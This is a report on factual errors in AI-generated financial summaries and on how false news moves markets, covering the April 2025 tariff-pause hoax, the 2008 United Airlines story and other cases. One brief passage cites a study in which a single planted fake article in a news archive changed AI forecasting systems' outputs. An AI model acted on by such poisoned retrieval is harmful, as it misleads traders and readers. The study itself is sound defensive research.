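The 10–20% error rate would overstate the errors in an ordinary news summary. In a pilot study of nine companies' reports, experts found 300 numbers that a reader could recover from the tables. Of these, 212 could be looked up in a single cell, and only 8 needed three or more quantities or a chain of calculations. A program that mostly copies numbers should therefore do much better than one that has to derive them. The risk of error is greater when a summary includes a growth rate or margin that the company did not publish itself.

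*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) examined whether a model's consistency is a guide to its accuracy. Each model answered about 6,100 questions that financial analysts had written about company filings from 1999 to 2019. Each question required finding a few values and calculating with them. Wang then sampled eight more answers for every question the model had got wrong and for 1,500 of those it had got right, and weighted the results to represent the full set. He counted an answer as confident if all eight matched the first.

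| Model | Wrong answers overall | Answers that were confident | Confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 82% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 36% | 15% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32% | 72% | 20% |

If an editor asked these models the same question again and trusted the answers that stayed the same, between about one in seven and one in four of those answers would still be wrong. Wang's results were better on 1,138 simpler questions about annual-report tables, where confident wrong answers made up 4–7% of all answers.

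These are small models that anyone can download. All three had instructions to work through each problem, but Wang switched off the step-by-step reasoning mode built into one of them. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do much better, so the table is weak evidence about the products that news agencies sell. Wang also estimates that 4–6% of the answers were marked incorrectly, with about as many errors in the models' favour as against them.

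Some of the mistakes matter to traders. A model might take the right numbers from a filing but apply the wrong operation or get the sign wrong. A sign error turns a fall in profit into a rise, and a reader who checked only that the digits appeared in the filing would miss it.

Wang also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, the numbers a model computes while it writes, to predict which answers were wrong. If reviewers had time to check 20% of Qwen's answers, choosing them with this classifier would catch 45% of the errors. Choosing at random would catch 20%, and the best combination of signals from the model's output would catch 38%. The method needs access to this internal activity, which a newsroom doesn't have when it rents a model from another company. A classifier trained on one of the two sets of questions worked less well on the other.

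Wang's test, like that of Zhang and colleagues, gave the model the document that contained the answer. The error rates therefore don't include mistakes a model makes when adding background from memory.

Neither Wang nor Zhang and colleagues tested earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with analysts. Bloomberg was selling AI summaries of these calls before it added AI summaries to its news stories. Error rates on filings may be a poor guide to error rates on calls, because a call has no table to copy from and speakers hedge, interrupt and correct themselves.

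### Errors in analysts' notes

Programs now write investment research as well as news. Fortune (2026) describes ASKB producing full research reports on request, with financial models and the arguments for and against buying a share. The system draws on Bloomberg News, market data and research from more than 800 providers. Shawn Edwards, Bloomberg's chief technology officer, said that AI models can judge the output in easy cases but people must assess the rest. Katz (2026), in *Bloomberg Overhauls Newsroom Leadership Amid AI Shift*, reports that a restructuring in November will put Bloomberg's research divisions under a single leadership as part of an effort to integrate news and research.

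Outsiders are much less likely to see an error in a research report than in a news story. The Washington Times found at least 20 stories whose summaries had been removed by searching Google. Banks and research firms send their notes to clients, usually under terms that restrict copying, and can send a correction to the same list. A client who finds a wrong figure will probably call the analyst rather than a newspaper. Even then, the client cannot tell from a wrong growth rate whether an analyst mistyped it or a model miscalculated it, and the firm has little reason to say which.

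Reports written on request are even harder to monitor, since each may have only one reader. If ASKB misstates a company's debt in a report for one fund manager, no other client has the same text to compare. Such an error is unlikely to move the share price unless the fund is large or the share is thinly traded. A wrong figure in a provider's note is more worrying because it could appear in many clients' reports at once.

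### Effect on prices

There is no evidence that the Netflix story, a faulty Bloomberg summary or the invented Rathi quotation moved a price. Netflix shares rose by more than 10% after the results, although the AP's headline was negative. If some readers sold because of the headline, buyers who had the right figures easily outweighed them.

The effect of the Bloomberg summaries is harder to judge because a summary and its article reach traders at about the same time, so a price move could be a response to either. Economists could compare price moves in the first minutes after stories with faulty summaries and after similar stories with correct ones, much as von Beschwitz and colleagues compared two versions of RavenPack's software. But only a few dozen corrections are known, and some involve stories about tariffs or politics rather than one company, so this comparison would probably detect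 only a large effect.

An error in an automated story seems more likely to affect the market if the company is small. Several outlets published the right comparison for Netflix's results the same day. Many of the companies that the AP added by using templates had no AP coverage before, and private investors seem to have traded their shares more once the stories appeared. If one of those stories had contained a forecast from before a share split, the only other account might have been the company's press release, which would not normally have mentioned the analysts' forecast.

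## How a false headline gains credibility as it is repeated

A reader can catch an error like the one in the Netflix story by checking another outlet, but this doesn't work when several outlets carry the same false claim, because each repetition looks like confirmation. On 7 April 2025, a false report that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs spread from an anonymous post on X, formerly Twitter, to the business channel CNBC and then to Reuters in under ten minutes.

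Investors had been hoping for such a report. Trump had announced sweeping import tariffs on 2 April, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 10.5% over the next two trading days, according to Kashyap and Agarwal in *Wall St resumes slide after White House denies report of tariff pause*. On the evening of Sunday 6 April, hedge-fund manager Bill Ackman publicly proposed a 90-day "time out".

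### The morning of 7 April

At about 8:30 on Monday a Fox News presenter asked Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett replied that "the president is going to decide what the president is going to decide". By 8:33 a journalist with more than 950,000 followers had posted a clip of the exchange on X. Anyone could have checked the later headline against the clip, but the headline didn't say where Hassett had supposedly spoken.

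The table draws on CNN's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025) and a fact-check by Czopek (2025), *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause*. The market values are from Dow Jones Market Data, as cited in Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting. The Insider's *U.S. stock market soars, then crashes within 30 minutes* is the source for the European offer and the edit at 11:36. Where the table gives a range of times, the accounts disagree.

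| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:01 | The European Commission publishes a statement on its proposal to abolish duties on American industrial goods |
| 10:08–10:09 | Share prices start to climb steeply |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an anonymous X account with about 700 followers, posts in capitals that Hassett says Trump is considering a 90-day pause for all countries except China |
| 10:12 | Traders cheer on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange; another account, T3 Live, posts the same headline |
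| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an anonymous account with about 850,000 followers and no link to Bloomberg, posts it too |
| 10:14–10:15 | A CNBC presenter reads the headline on air |
| 10:15–10:18 | CNBC shows it as a banner on screen |
| 10:18 | The S&P 500 companies are worth $2.4 trillion more than at 10:08 |
| 10:19–10:20 | Reuters reports the claim, citing CNBC |
| 10:33 | CNBC reports that the White House press secretary calls the claim "fake news" |
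| 10:38 | A White House account on X denies it |
| 10:41 | The S&P 500 companies have lost $2.5 trillion since 10:18 |
| 11:36 | Reuters removes the supposed interview from its story and adds the denial |
| 12:28 | Reuters withdraws the story |
| Close | The S&P 500 ends the day down 0.2% |

Reuters reported the claim a minute or two after prices peaked, so its report can't have caused the rise, though it may have slowed the fall. Prices started falling about 15 minutes before the White House denied the claim. Some traders had probably noticed that nobody could find a source. The market news site ForexLive had warned at 10:14 that the origin was unclear, and the CNBC presenter David Faber had told viewers that the channel was still trying to find the source.

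### Why the percentages differ

News outlets reported rises ranging from about 3% to 8%, mostly because they measured from different starting points. The S&P 500 had closed at 5,074 on Friday and opened 4.7% lower on Monday. It peaked at about 5,247, which was 3.4% above Friday's close.

| Starting point | Approximate index level | Rise to the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Friday's close | 5,074 | 3.4% |
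| Just before the headline | 4,950 | Nearly 6% |
| Monday's opening level | 4,836 | 8.5% |

*How one tweet sent the US stock market on a $2.4 trillion rollercoaster* (The Journal) gives the 6% figure, and the middle index level follows from it. *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (Axios, 2025) gives an 8% swing, close to the last row. *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause* (Roberts, 2025) gives "over 7%" without a starting point.

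An event study of the headline should start just before the news, so it would use the middle row. The dollar figures are consistent with that row. Kashyap and Agarwal report that the 10.5% fall had erased nearly $5 trillion, so the index was worth roughly $42 trillion on Friday evening, and $2.4 trillion is a little under 6% of that. The 8.5% figure includes a recovery that began before the first known post of the headline.

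The false tariff headline probably accounts for most of the 6% spike. Some of the rise might have been a reaction to the European offer, but traders would have had no reason to reverse that part when the headline was shown to be false, and the whole gain had gone by 10:41. The 0.2% fall at the close is weak evidence of the headline's effect, because later that day Trump threatened China with a further 50% tariff and also said he was open to talks with other countries.

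### Circular sourcing

In circular sourcing, outlets cite one another and none has the original source. The old United Airlines bankruptcy story that resurfaced in 2008 also reached traders through a series of intermediaries. In April 2025, reporters asked most of the people who had repeated a false headline where they got it.

| Who repeated it | Source given | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hammer Capital | CNBC and Reuters, later "trading desks" | CNBC and Reuters carried the claim only after Hammer Capital's post |
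| Walter Bloomberg | Reuters, later a post by T3 Trading Group | Reuters came six or seven minutes later |
| CNBC | A "headline", which its live blog called a "wire headline" | CNBC has not named the wire |
| Reuters | "An interview", later CNBC | Hassett said no such thing, and CNBC had not confirmed the claim |

When NBC News asked Hammer Capital's owner for evidence, the owner pointed to a Reuters headline as the source of the post, but Reuters published it at 10:20, nine minutes after the post appeared. investingLive received a similar reply from an account that claimed to be citing CNBC but had posted before CNBC mentioned the rumour (*The Hassett comment that turned around markets likely didn't happen*, 2025).

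While prices were rising, the claim passed from X to CNBC to Reuters. The sourcing became circular only later, when early posters responded to challenges by citing outlets that had copied the claim after them. Circular sourcing therefore explains very little of the rise. It helps explain why the headline was hard to discredit, because anyone who looked for the source found respected outlets whose reports led back to the same post.

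Reuters may have made a similar mistake on a smaller scale. Two unnamed Reuters journalists told The Desk, for *Reuters publishes false report on Trump tariffs* (2025), that the agency based its alert on the Walter Bloomberg post but waited to send it until CNBC aired a similar report. If so, Reuters treated CNBC as a second source even though both reports had the same origin. A two-source rule doesn't prevent this unless someone checks that the sources are independent. This account rests on anonymous testimony to one trade site, whose author used to work for Reuters, but it is compatible with Reuters' own statement, which mentions only CNBC.

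A typo may also link the two outlets. CNN's transcription of the CNBC banner has "expect China" instead of "except China", as does the opening sentence of the Reuters story quoted in Mediaite's *CNBC And Reuters Fuel Market Chaos With Inaccurate Reporting*. This would fit with Reuters copying the banner, but Wealth Professional's transcription of the banner has the correct word, so the match could be a coincidence.

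The headline also looked more authoritative than it was. Hammer Capital and Walter Bloomberg both had the blue badge that X sells to subscribers, and both wrote in capitals, like a news-agency alert. The Walter Bloomberg account mostly copies genuine headlines from Bloomberg's terminal, so its followers had good reason to expect this one to be genuine too. According to The New European's *Was Trump’s market carnage the plan all along?*, the small newswire Benzinga then sent out the claim, which appeared two minutes later on Bloomberg's own platform under Benzinga's name.

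### The rally as evidence

A false headline can gain credibility when people treat a price move as evidence for the headline thought to have caused it. The owner of the Walter Bloomberg account said in a message to the Wall Street Journal, relayed by Wealth Professional, that they found nothing on the main wires, traced the headline to the T3 post, and then judged it reliable "given the market movement (+4.5%)".

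CNBC's presenters had also seen the rally before the headline. They were searching their screens for its cause when Carl Quintanilla said, "I think we can go with this headline". Reuters' story was meant to explain why Wall Street had reversed course. In all three cases, people were already looking for the cause of a market move when they saw the headline, which probably made them less inclined to doubt it.

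Whether a rally is good evidence depends on how often false headlines cause rallies too. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence,

P(true | rally) = P(rally | true) × P(true) / [P(rally | true) × P(true) + P(rally | false) × P(false)]

Suppose a reader gives the headline a 10% chance of being true and believes that prices would rally 90% of the time if it were. If false headlines set off a rally only 10% of the time, a rally should raise the reader's estimate to 50%. If traders bought just as readily on a false headline, the estimate should stay at 10%. The rally is evidence that the headline is true only if some buyers have information beyond it.

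Paying clients of a news agency see an alert before it reaches X, so a market that moves before the public posts can be a sign of genuine news. In this case, prices were rising two or three minutes before Hammer Capital's post and four or five before Walter Bloomberg's. The owner's inference that the news was genuine wasn't absurd, but the absence of a report from the main wires should have counted heavily against it.

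Price feedback could explain how Walter Bloomberg, CNBC and Reuters behaved from 10:13 onwards, but not the first few minutes of the rise, when there was no public headline to confirm. A private message among traders could have started the rise, as could the European offer or a recovery that, according to The New European, had begun at about 9:45 and sped up by 10:09. If the rise had nothing to do with Hassett at first, somebody may have attached the headline to a rally already under way, and the feedback would have mattered even more. Only private messages and trading records could show what started the rise.

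### What CNBC and Reuters said

CNBC said it had "aired unconfirmed information in a banner" while chasing news of the market's moves, and that its reporters had quickly corrected this on air. According to the Wall Street Journal, an employee had wrongly believed that colleagues had confirmed the report. CNBC would not tell NPR where the information had come from. Its reporters repeatedly told viewers that the White House had not confirmed the claim, but the banner did not include this warning, so a trader watching with the sound off would have missed it.

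Reuters (2025) said in a short notice that it had drawn on a CNBC headline, that the White House had denied the report and that it "regrets its error". The notice appeared almost two hours after the denial. The original story still contained Hassett's supposed interview until 11:36. By then Reuters had sent out a market report, with prices from 11:18, in which Kashyap and Agarwal called the tariff report erroneous. They named CNBC as having carried the claim but did not mention Reuters' own story.

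### Where the headline came from

Nobody has established who first wrote the headline. Financial Times reporters found nothing earlier than Hammer Capital's post at 10:11, according to Opanasenko's summary of their work (*FT*). Hammer Capital's owner insists that "trading desks started sending out this headline at 10:09". The owner of Walter Bloomberg also claims to have seen it at 10:09, on X, but reporters have found no post there from that time.

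The timing of the rally gives the trading-desk story some support, but the only document offered for it is doubtful. A screenshot of an apparent Goldman Sachs note containing the headline circulated afterwards, but the bank told NBC News that it had searched its e-mail and found no evidence that the note was authentic. Hammer Capital's owner said publicly that they had traded on the swing, which is a possible motive for spreading a rumour but doesn't show that the owner invented this one.

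Most accounts treat the headline as a distortion of the Fox News interview. The 90 days probably did come from the interview, but somebody must have added the exception for China, which was in neither the question nor Hassett's answer. The exception was easy to guess because China had retaliated against the tariffs on 4 April.

### The real pause two days later

On 9 April Trump suspended many of the country-specific tariffs for 90 days and raised those on China. The S&P 500 rose 9.5% to 5,456.90, according to ABC News' *S&P 500 soars 9.5% to one of its biggest gains since WWII* (2025). The rise was broad, with the average share gaining about 8.3% that day, according to *Understanding Sectoral Responses to Tariff Uncertainty via a High-Dimensional Mediation Analysis* (2026).

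The real policy matched the false headline closely enough, including the exception for China, to raise suspicion of a leak. Officials' statements suggest otherwise. On 7 April Trump told a reporter, "we're not looking at that". An administration official told NOTUS that Trump was privately discussing a pause with certain aides on Tuesday 8 April, the day after the headline. In Associated Press' *Trump says he had been thinking of making tariff pause* (2025), Trump recalled thinking about it "over the last few days", which could include Monday 7 April. A leak is possible, but no one has produced evidence of one.

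The pause does show that traders were right about how much such a decision would raise prices, and reasonable to think it possible. The price moves also allow a rough estimate of how strongly they believed the headline on Monday. A price should move by an event's full effect multiplied by the change in the event's probability. If investors had given a pause no chance before Wednesday, its full effect was about 9.5%, and a 6% rise on Monday implies that the headline raised the probability by about 63 percentage points. If they had already given it a 20% chance, the full effect was nearer 12% and the increase about 50 points.

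Either figure is high for a claim that Trump was only considering a pause. Some of the buying may not have reflected belief in the claim, because short sellers often have to buy shares back to limit their losses when prices jump. Hammer Capital predicted such a "squeeze" in its post.

Trump's later pause does not show that buying on the headline was good judgement, because the post was unsourced and Hassett had not said what it claimed. Someone who bought the index at Monday's peak was down 5% by Tuesday's close and up about 4% by Wednesday's. *The end of the world, or an artificial crisis?* describes Monday's swing as a sign of how binary the market had become, while The New European argues that investors were acting on what they wanted to be true. These explanations are compatible, since a large possible gain gives a trader a rational reason to react to weak evidence and a reason to hope.

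### Programs that repeat errors

People made the known editorial mistakes on 7 April, and there is no sign that a language model wrote the headline. But trading software probably sped up the buying, as NBC News suggested.

There is still little research on language models passing errors to one another in financial content, and the clearest experiment on repetition used ordinary news. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports a small test in which AI repeatedly rewrote 100 BuzzFeed articles. The share of questions about the content that could still be answered correctly fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers each time. Some of that loss probably came from omitted details, not invented ones. Unlike these rewrites, which lost accurate information, the outlets in April 2025 repeated a false headline almost word for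 word.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) provides some evidence, from a simulated market, of what happens when many trading agents read the same misleading text. Agents built on three language models traded an asset whose true value the researchers knew. With neutral commentary, prices stayed closer to that value than in a market of random traders, however many agents took part. With commentary designed to mislead, the average gap between price and value grew as agents replaced random traders. When agents did all the trading, the gap was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders.

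The explanation is statistical. Suppose each of n agents makes an error with two parts, one that all of them share because they read the same news and one of its own. The variance (a measure of the typical size) of their average error is then

variance of the shared part + variance of the individual part / n

Adding agents averages out their individual errors but not the error they share, so a thousand agents misled by one feed have the same shared error as ten. The study is reasonably good evidence for this mechanism, but the size of the effect depends on how misleading the researchers made the commentary. The agents also erred together because they shared a source, not because they copied one another.

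A false headline may not need to be repeated to mislead a program. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (November 2026) tested AI forecasting systems that search an archive of news before they answer. Each archive held about 3,000 passages of genuine financial news from the previous two weeks. A single fake article was enough to change the systems' forecasts.

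## How fast prices move on false news and how fully they recover

A false story can sharply move a share price within minutes. On 8 September 2008, traders came across a report that the parent company of United Airlines had filed for bankruptcy, and its shares lost three-quarters of their value within minutes. The report was accurate when a newspaper first printed it in December 2002, but it was no longer true.

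Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009) tracked United's share price for the next two and a half weeks in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They chose this case because the correct price is unusually easy to identify. Most news mixes useful information with error, but here the second report cancelled out the first. Investors heard that United was bankrupt and, about twenty minutes later, that it wasn't, so they ended up knowing no more about the airline than before. The price should therefore have returned to where it would otherwise have been, and any remaining gap was a mistake by the market. The episode also seems to have been an accident, with no forger trading on it.

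In an older case, shares in EntreMed, a biotechnology company, soared after the New York Times put one of its discoveries on the front page, although the journal Nature had published the finding more than five months earlier. The discovery was real and could still affect EntreMed's profits, so investors may have had good reason to buy, whereas United's six-year-old bankruptcy had no bearing on its future.

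### United Airlines, 8 September 2008

The old article came from the Chicago Tribune. On Sunday 7 September it apparently got onto the list of most-viewed business stories on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper, where it carried no date. A Google News program found the page and indexed it as a new story. On Monday an employee of a financial information company, who was searching the internet for recent bankruptcies, came across it and sent a summary with a link to Bloomberg's service for professional clients. The article gave United's share price as 97 cents, but the shares were trading at about $12 that morning, so an attentive reader could have spotted the mistake.

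Times in the table are in New York time. The shares were at $11.85 when the summary went out, and the last column shows how much of the fall from that price they had regained.

| Time | Event | Share price | Fall regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:53 | The employee sends the summary | $11.85 | |
| 10:57 | The price starts to drop sharply | | |
| 11:00 | Lowest price of the day | $3.00 | 0% |
| 11:03 | A headline citing the article appears on Bloomberg News | | |
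| 11:07 | Nasdaq halts trading | About $8 | 56% |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg runs a headline with United's denial | | |
| 11:29 | Bloomberg says the story is a mistake and dates from 2002 | | |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes | About $11.25 | 93% |
| Close | | $10.92 | 89% |

The shares had closed at $12.30 on Friday, so the low was 76% below that price and Monday's close was 11.2% below it. At the low, United had lost roughly $1.2 billion of its $1.6 billion market value.

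The Bloomberg News headline came three minutes after the low, so it can't have caused the crash, much as the Reuters report of 7 April 2025 came after prices had peaked. The summary is the more likely trigger. Prices began to fall four minutes after it appeared and reached their low three minutes later. A study by Lei and Li, summarised by Carvalho and colleagues, found that traders used aggressive orders that can take the best prices on several exchanges at once. They traded more often and in more places, but their individual trades were no larger than usual.

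More than half of the rebound happened before anyone publicly denied the story. Some buyers may have opened the link and noticed the 97 cents, while others may have thought $3 was too cheap even for a bankrupt airline. The recovery didn't help investors who had sold at the bottom. Someone who sold 100 shares at $3.00 received $300 and would have paid about $1,125 to buy them back at 12:30.

### Estimating the price without the false story

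The 11.2% loss at the close could have had other causes. To follow the price over several days, Carvalho and colleagues needed an estimate of what it would have done without the false story. They used a larger version of the market model, in which United's return depends on three things instead of one:

r_UA − r = c + β_M (r_M − r) + β_A (r_A − r) + β_O (r_O − r) + e

Here r_UA is the return on United's shares, r is the interest rate on a safe investment, and r_M, r_A and r_O are the returns on the S&P 500, an index of the world's airlines, and crude oil. The β values are again sensitivities, c is a constant, and e is what the three factors don't explain.

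The economists first estimated the β values from 15-minute price changes between 3 March and 5 September 2008, the last trading day before the false story. β_M was 1.90, so a 1% rise in the market went with a rise of almost 2% in United's shares if airline shares and oil prices didn't change. The β for airlines was between 1.3 and 1.4, and the β for oil was about the same size but negative, since higher oil prices raise fuel costs. If the market rises 0.5%, airlines rise 0.2% and oil rises 0.3% in one 15-minute interval, the model predicts a rise of about 0.8% for United.

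They then took the real movements of the market, airlines and oil from 8 September onwards and worked out United's predicted return for each interval, with e set to zero. Adding these returns to Friday's closing price gave a path for the price without the false story:

predicted log price = log of Friday's close + sum of the predicted returns since then

The model is far from perfect. It explains about 40% of the variation in United's returns, and in a typical 15-minute interval it misses by 1.3%. These misses add up as time passes, so the economists drew error bands around the predicted price that widen with the number of intervals n:

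band = predicted log price ± k × 0.013 × √n

The band extends k standard errors on each side, where k is 1 or 2. A trading day has 26 intervals of 15 minutes, which gives the approximate widths in this table.

| End of trading on | One standard error | Two standard errors | United's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | 7% | 13% | Below the two-error band |
| 10 September | 11% | 23% | Below the two-error band |
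| 12 September | 15% | 30% | Just below the one-error band |
| 16 September | 18% | 35% | Almost exactly at the predicted price |

The shares reached the predicted price on 16 September, the seventh trading day counting 8 September as the first. The size of the gap from the predicted price is a better measure of recovery than a return inside the bands, because the bands widen and a share can get back inside them without recovering much. From 9 to 12 September the shares traded on average 19% below the predicted price, and at worst 25% below. The average gap was 1.6% on 16 September and 0.3% from 16 to 24 September.

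United's shares kept falling after the story was known to be false and touched $9.12 on 11 September, so the 11.2% loss at Monday's close understates the gap for the rest of the first week.

The result holds when the method changes. Carvalho and colleagues repeated the analysis with 30-minute, 60-minute and daily data. They also built the bands by resampling the model's past errors a thousand times, which avoids assuming that the errors follow a standard statistical distribution. When they added three more factors that economists often use to explain share returns, the shares were back at the predicted price on the sixth day rather than the seventh.

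Checks like these can't change the fact that the evidence comes from one company in one week. The gap reflects everything specific to United after 8 September, and the false story is only the most obvious part of that. The shares also returned to the predicted path just as the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September, when predictions from a model estimated on calmer months could easily have been wrong. The model fitted closely over the following days, which is some reassurance that they weren't.

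### Other airlines fell too

Shares in American, Continental, Delta and US Airways dropped at the same moment as United's. At their lowest they were down 25.6% to 31.8%, and they closed down 2.5% to 5.3%. The five airlines together had lost about $3.5 billion in market value at the low and more than $500 million at the close.

Other airlines' shares could have risen instead, because a rival's bankruptcy leaves more passengers for everyone else. Economists call this the competitive effect. The opposite effect, contagion, arises because a bankruptcy can reveal that costs are too high or demand too weak across the industry, and may unsettle shared suppliers and customers. The two effects are hard to measure in real bankruptcies, which investors usually see coming. Nobody could have predicted this false report, and traders evidently expected contagion to dominate, as earlier research had found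 for industries with heavy debts.

In the same model, estimated separately for each airline, the other airlines recovered about as slowly as United. American and Continental followed almost the same pattern as United. Delta and US Airways got closer to their predicted prices on the first day, but still needed about a week to reach them.

Carvalho and colleagues interpret these similar recoveries as a lasting effect of the false story on the whole group. But something else could have weighed on US airlines that week, and the model would have missed it if it didn't show up in the S&P 500, the oil price or a worldwide airline index. The airline index fell by no more than 2% on the morning of the false story and closed 0.45% higher. The story clearly caused the sudden drops at 11:00, but the evidence that it also caused the slow part of the recovery is weaker.

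### Explanations for the slow recovery

Carvalho and colleagues tested three explanations and found little support for any of them.

The price does not seem to have stayed low because the crash frightened traders away. Investors pay less for shares that are hard to sell, but a lasting drop in trading should have kept the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices wide. That gap was 6 cents at the close on 8 September, which is high but not extraordinary, and never more than 3 cents at the close on the following days, close to the average for 2008. Trading volume also tended to be higher than a model of normal volume predicted.

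Investors might also have lost confidence in news about United. In a theory by the economists Epstein and Schneider, people who can't judge how reliable their information is assume the worst, so they react more strongly to bad news than to good. The theory allows a shock to one company's news to depress its price for some time, as happened to United. It also implies larger price swings than usual and more sharp falls relative to sharp rises, but neither occurred after 8 September. United's shares never swung much more than the model predicted, and on three days they swung much less. On the next four trading days, sharp falls were less prominent than predicted.

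An anonymous referee suggested the third explanation, the banking crisis. In July 2008 United had reached a deal with Chase, part of JPMorgan Chase, which paid it $600 million in advance for frequent-flier miles and was due to free up another $350 million. United's shares rose 67% on the day the deal was announced. In the week of the false story, JPMorgan was demanding up to $5 billion in extra collateral from Lehman, and investors who knew this might have feared that United would be next. The economists added an index of financial companies to the model. The index strongly predicted United's returns, but adding it hardly changed the predicted price after 8 September.

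The slow recovery therefore has no good explanation. In *How Well Do Financial Markets Separate News from Noise?*, Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2011) add that corrections may ordinarily take even longer, since readers can seldom separate true from false as clearly as in this case. They also note that a week is a long time for a price to be wrong but probably too short to affect how much companies invest.

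### A shorter estimate

*Sell the rumour, buy the fact?* (Marshall, Visaltanachoti and Cooper, 2014), a second study of the episode, found a somewhat faster recovery. It put United's fall at 73% and the combined loss for airlines and United's suppliers at $4.2 billion. It found that the false story depressed United's shares for four days, while the other companies rebounded after the retraction.

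Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmark. According to Carvalho and colleagues, an earlier version of the Marshall paper compared United's price with its level just before the story, without adjusting for the market, airlines or oil. By that measure, the shares recovered on Monday 15 September, when they first traded above their earlier level, with four trading days in between (9 to 12 September). In the model, the recovery came one day later. For other airlines, Marshall and colleagues looked at broad industry indices, which barely moved, whereas the New York Fed study looked at four individual American companies.

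Both studies leave the delay unexplained. Marshall and colleagues tested the idea that prices adjust slowly because news spreads gradually among investors. If that were the reason, one would expect the shares of United's suppliers to lag, because their investors pay less attention to news about United. Yet United's own price lagged, even though its investors had every reason to notice the retraction at once. There was also no obvious obstacle to buying the shares while they were cheap.

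### When somebody plants the story

Carvalho and colleagues expected price moves caused by hoaxes to reverse more completely than those caused by accidental false news. A forger who drives a price down will probably want to buy at the bottom, and that buying helps push the price back up. But the price moves caused by the two hoaxes they mention did not reverse completely the same day.

On 7 April 1999 a fake Bloomberg web page announced a takeover of PairGain Technologies, and the shares rose by more than 30%. The hoax was exposed during the day, but the shares still closed 10.3% up. Emulex shares fell by more than 58% after the forged press release of 2000 and closed 6.5% down. Emulex regained almost nine-tenths of its loss, about the same as United, while PairGain lost only about two-thirds of its gain. One forger's trades are probably too small to affect the price much once everybody knows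 the news is false. Neither closing figure is adjusted for the market's move on the day, and the PairGain hoax may have made some investors wonder whether the company was a real takeover target.

In a similar hoax, Twitter's shares jumped by nearly 8% at about 11:39 on 14 July 2015 after a false report of a $31 billion bid for the company, according to *Paper on financial ‘Fake News’ the Most Downloaded*, SUNY Poly's account of research by its finance professor Matthew Brigada and William Pratt. Carl Quintanilla of CNBC was among those who passed the report on, but within five minutes he told viewers that the site behind it was a hoax and had nothing to do with Bloomberg News. The share price then reacted to the correction.

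Brigada and Pratt compared trading in Twitter's shares with trading in its options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. Before genuine news, people with inside knowledge often trade options first, since a small outlay can bring a large profit, and their trades then influence the share price. In this case the shares moved first and the options followed. Brigada and Pratt conclude that both uninformed traders and those who knew about the hoax preferred to trade the shares.

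This suggests that a takeover headline may be false if it moves the shares while the options lag behind, since it then looks less like a leak from people who know about a deal. One hoax does not establish how reliable this sign is, and many genuine bids presumably surprise the options market too. The sign would also be of little use to a program that has to decide within a second.

### The hacked Associated Press account

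At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, the Associated Press's Twitter account, which had probably been hacked, falsely reported explosions at the White House and an injury to the president. In minute-by-minute data, the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies fell by about 1% in a couple of minutes and recovered in about the same time (D'Errico, Stefani and colleagues, 2013, *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation*).

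They put the temporary loss at $130 billion. If that was 1% of the total value, the total was $13 trillion. The 30 companies in the index were worth far less, so the figure must cover a much wider set of shares.

Other users forwarded the message about 4,000 times in less than a minute. D'Errico and colleagues argue that a single message cannot explain such a fall, and that its spread and high-speed automated trading probably both contributed. They also suggest that investors trusted the message because of the agency's reputation and the account's verification mark. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers use the example to motivate a mathematical model of how opinions spread. They do not test the explanations or show how much of the selling was automated.

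The market recovered in minutes, while United's shares took days. It was probably much easier to confirm that the White House was intact than to value a troubled airline. Investors didn't have to revalue the 30 companies, because their earnings had never been in question.

### The energy secretary's tanker post

At 1:02 p.m. in New York on Tuesday 10 March 2026, the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, wrote on his official X account that the navy had "successfully escorted an oil tanker" through the Strait of Hormuz, which was false. About a fifth of the world's oil normally travels through the strait, but the war that the United States and Israel had been fighting with Iran since 28 February had almost closed it. Oil prices dropped at once, because an open strait would mean more oil.

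There had been no escort. An Energy Department spokesperson told AFP that staff had miscaptioned a video clip, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards called the claim a "pure falsehood". Two days later Wright took "full ownership" of the mistake and said he would review the department's posts himself, according to Bloomberg's *Wright Says He Takes ‘Full Ownership’ for Erroneous Tanker Post* (2026).

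The 19% fall in oil prices that many headlines reported is the drop from Monday's settlement, the official closing price for oil futures, to Tuesday's lowest price, so it includes several hours of falling prices before the post. World Oil's *Oil drops 12% as uncertainty surrounds Strait of Hormuz tanker traffic* (2026) lists other reasons for the decline, including talk of releasing emergency oil stocks and waiving sanctions. Trump had also predicted on Monday that the war would end soon.

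The prices in the table come from Business Recorder's *Oil dives, settles down 11% after Trump predicts Middle East de-escalation* (2026), Oninvest's *WTI crude oil down 19%, Brent below $82* (2026), Dawn's *Oil prices fall 15pc after US Navy escorts tanker through Hormuz* (2026), Cingari's *Crude Sinks To $79 As US Navy Escorts Oil Tanker* (2026), and Argus Media's *Hormuz escort claim pushes oil futures lower* (2026). The overnight high is from Sprague Energy's *Oil Market Extends Selloff as War De-Escalation Hopes Shake Supply Fears* (2026). Brent is the international benchmark for crude oil.

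| Time on 10 March | US crude, per barrel | Brent, per barrel |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's settlement | $94.77 | $98.96 |
| Overnight high | $91.48 | |
| 1:15 p.m., 13 minutes after the post | | $84.09 |
| 1:26 p.m. | Just under $80 | |
| Lowest price, in the afternoon | $76.73 | $81.16 |
| 1:40 p.m. | About $81 | |
| After the deletion and denials | Above $85 | Above $90 |
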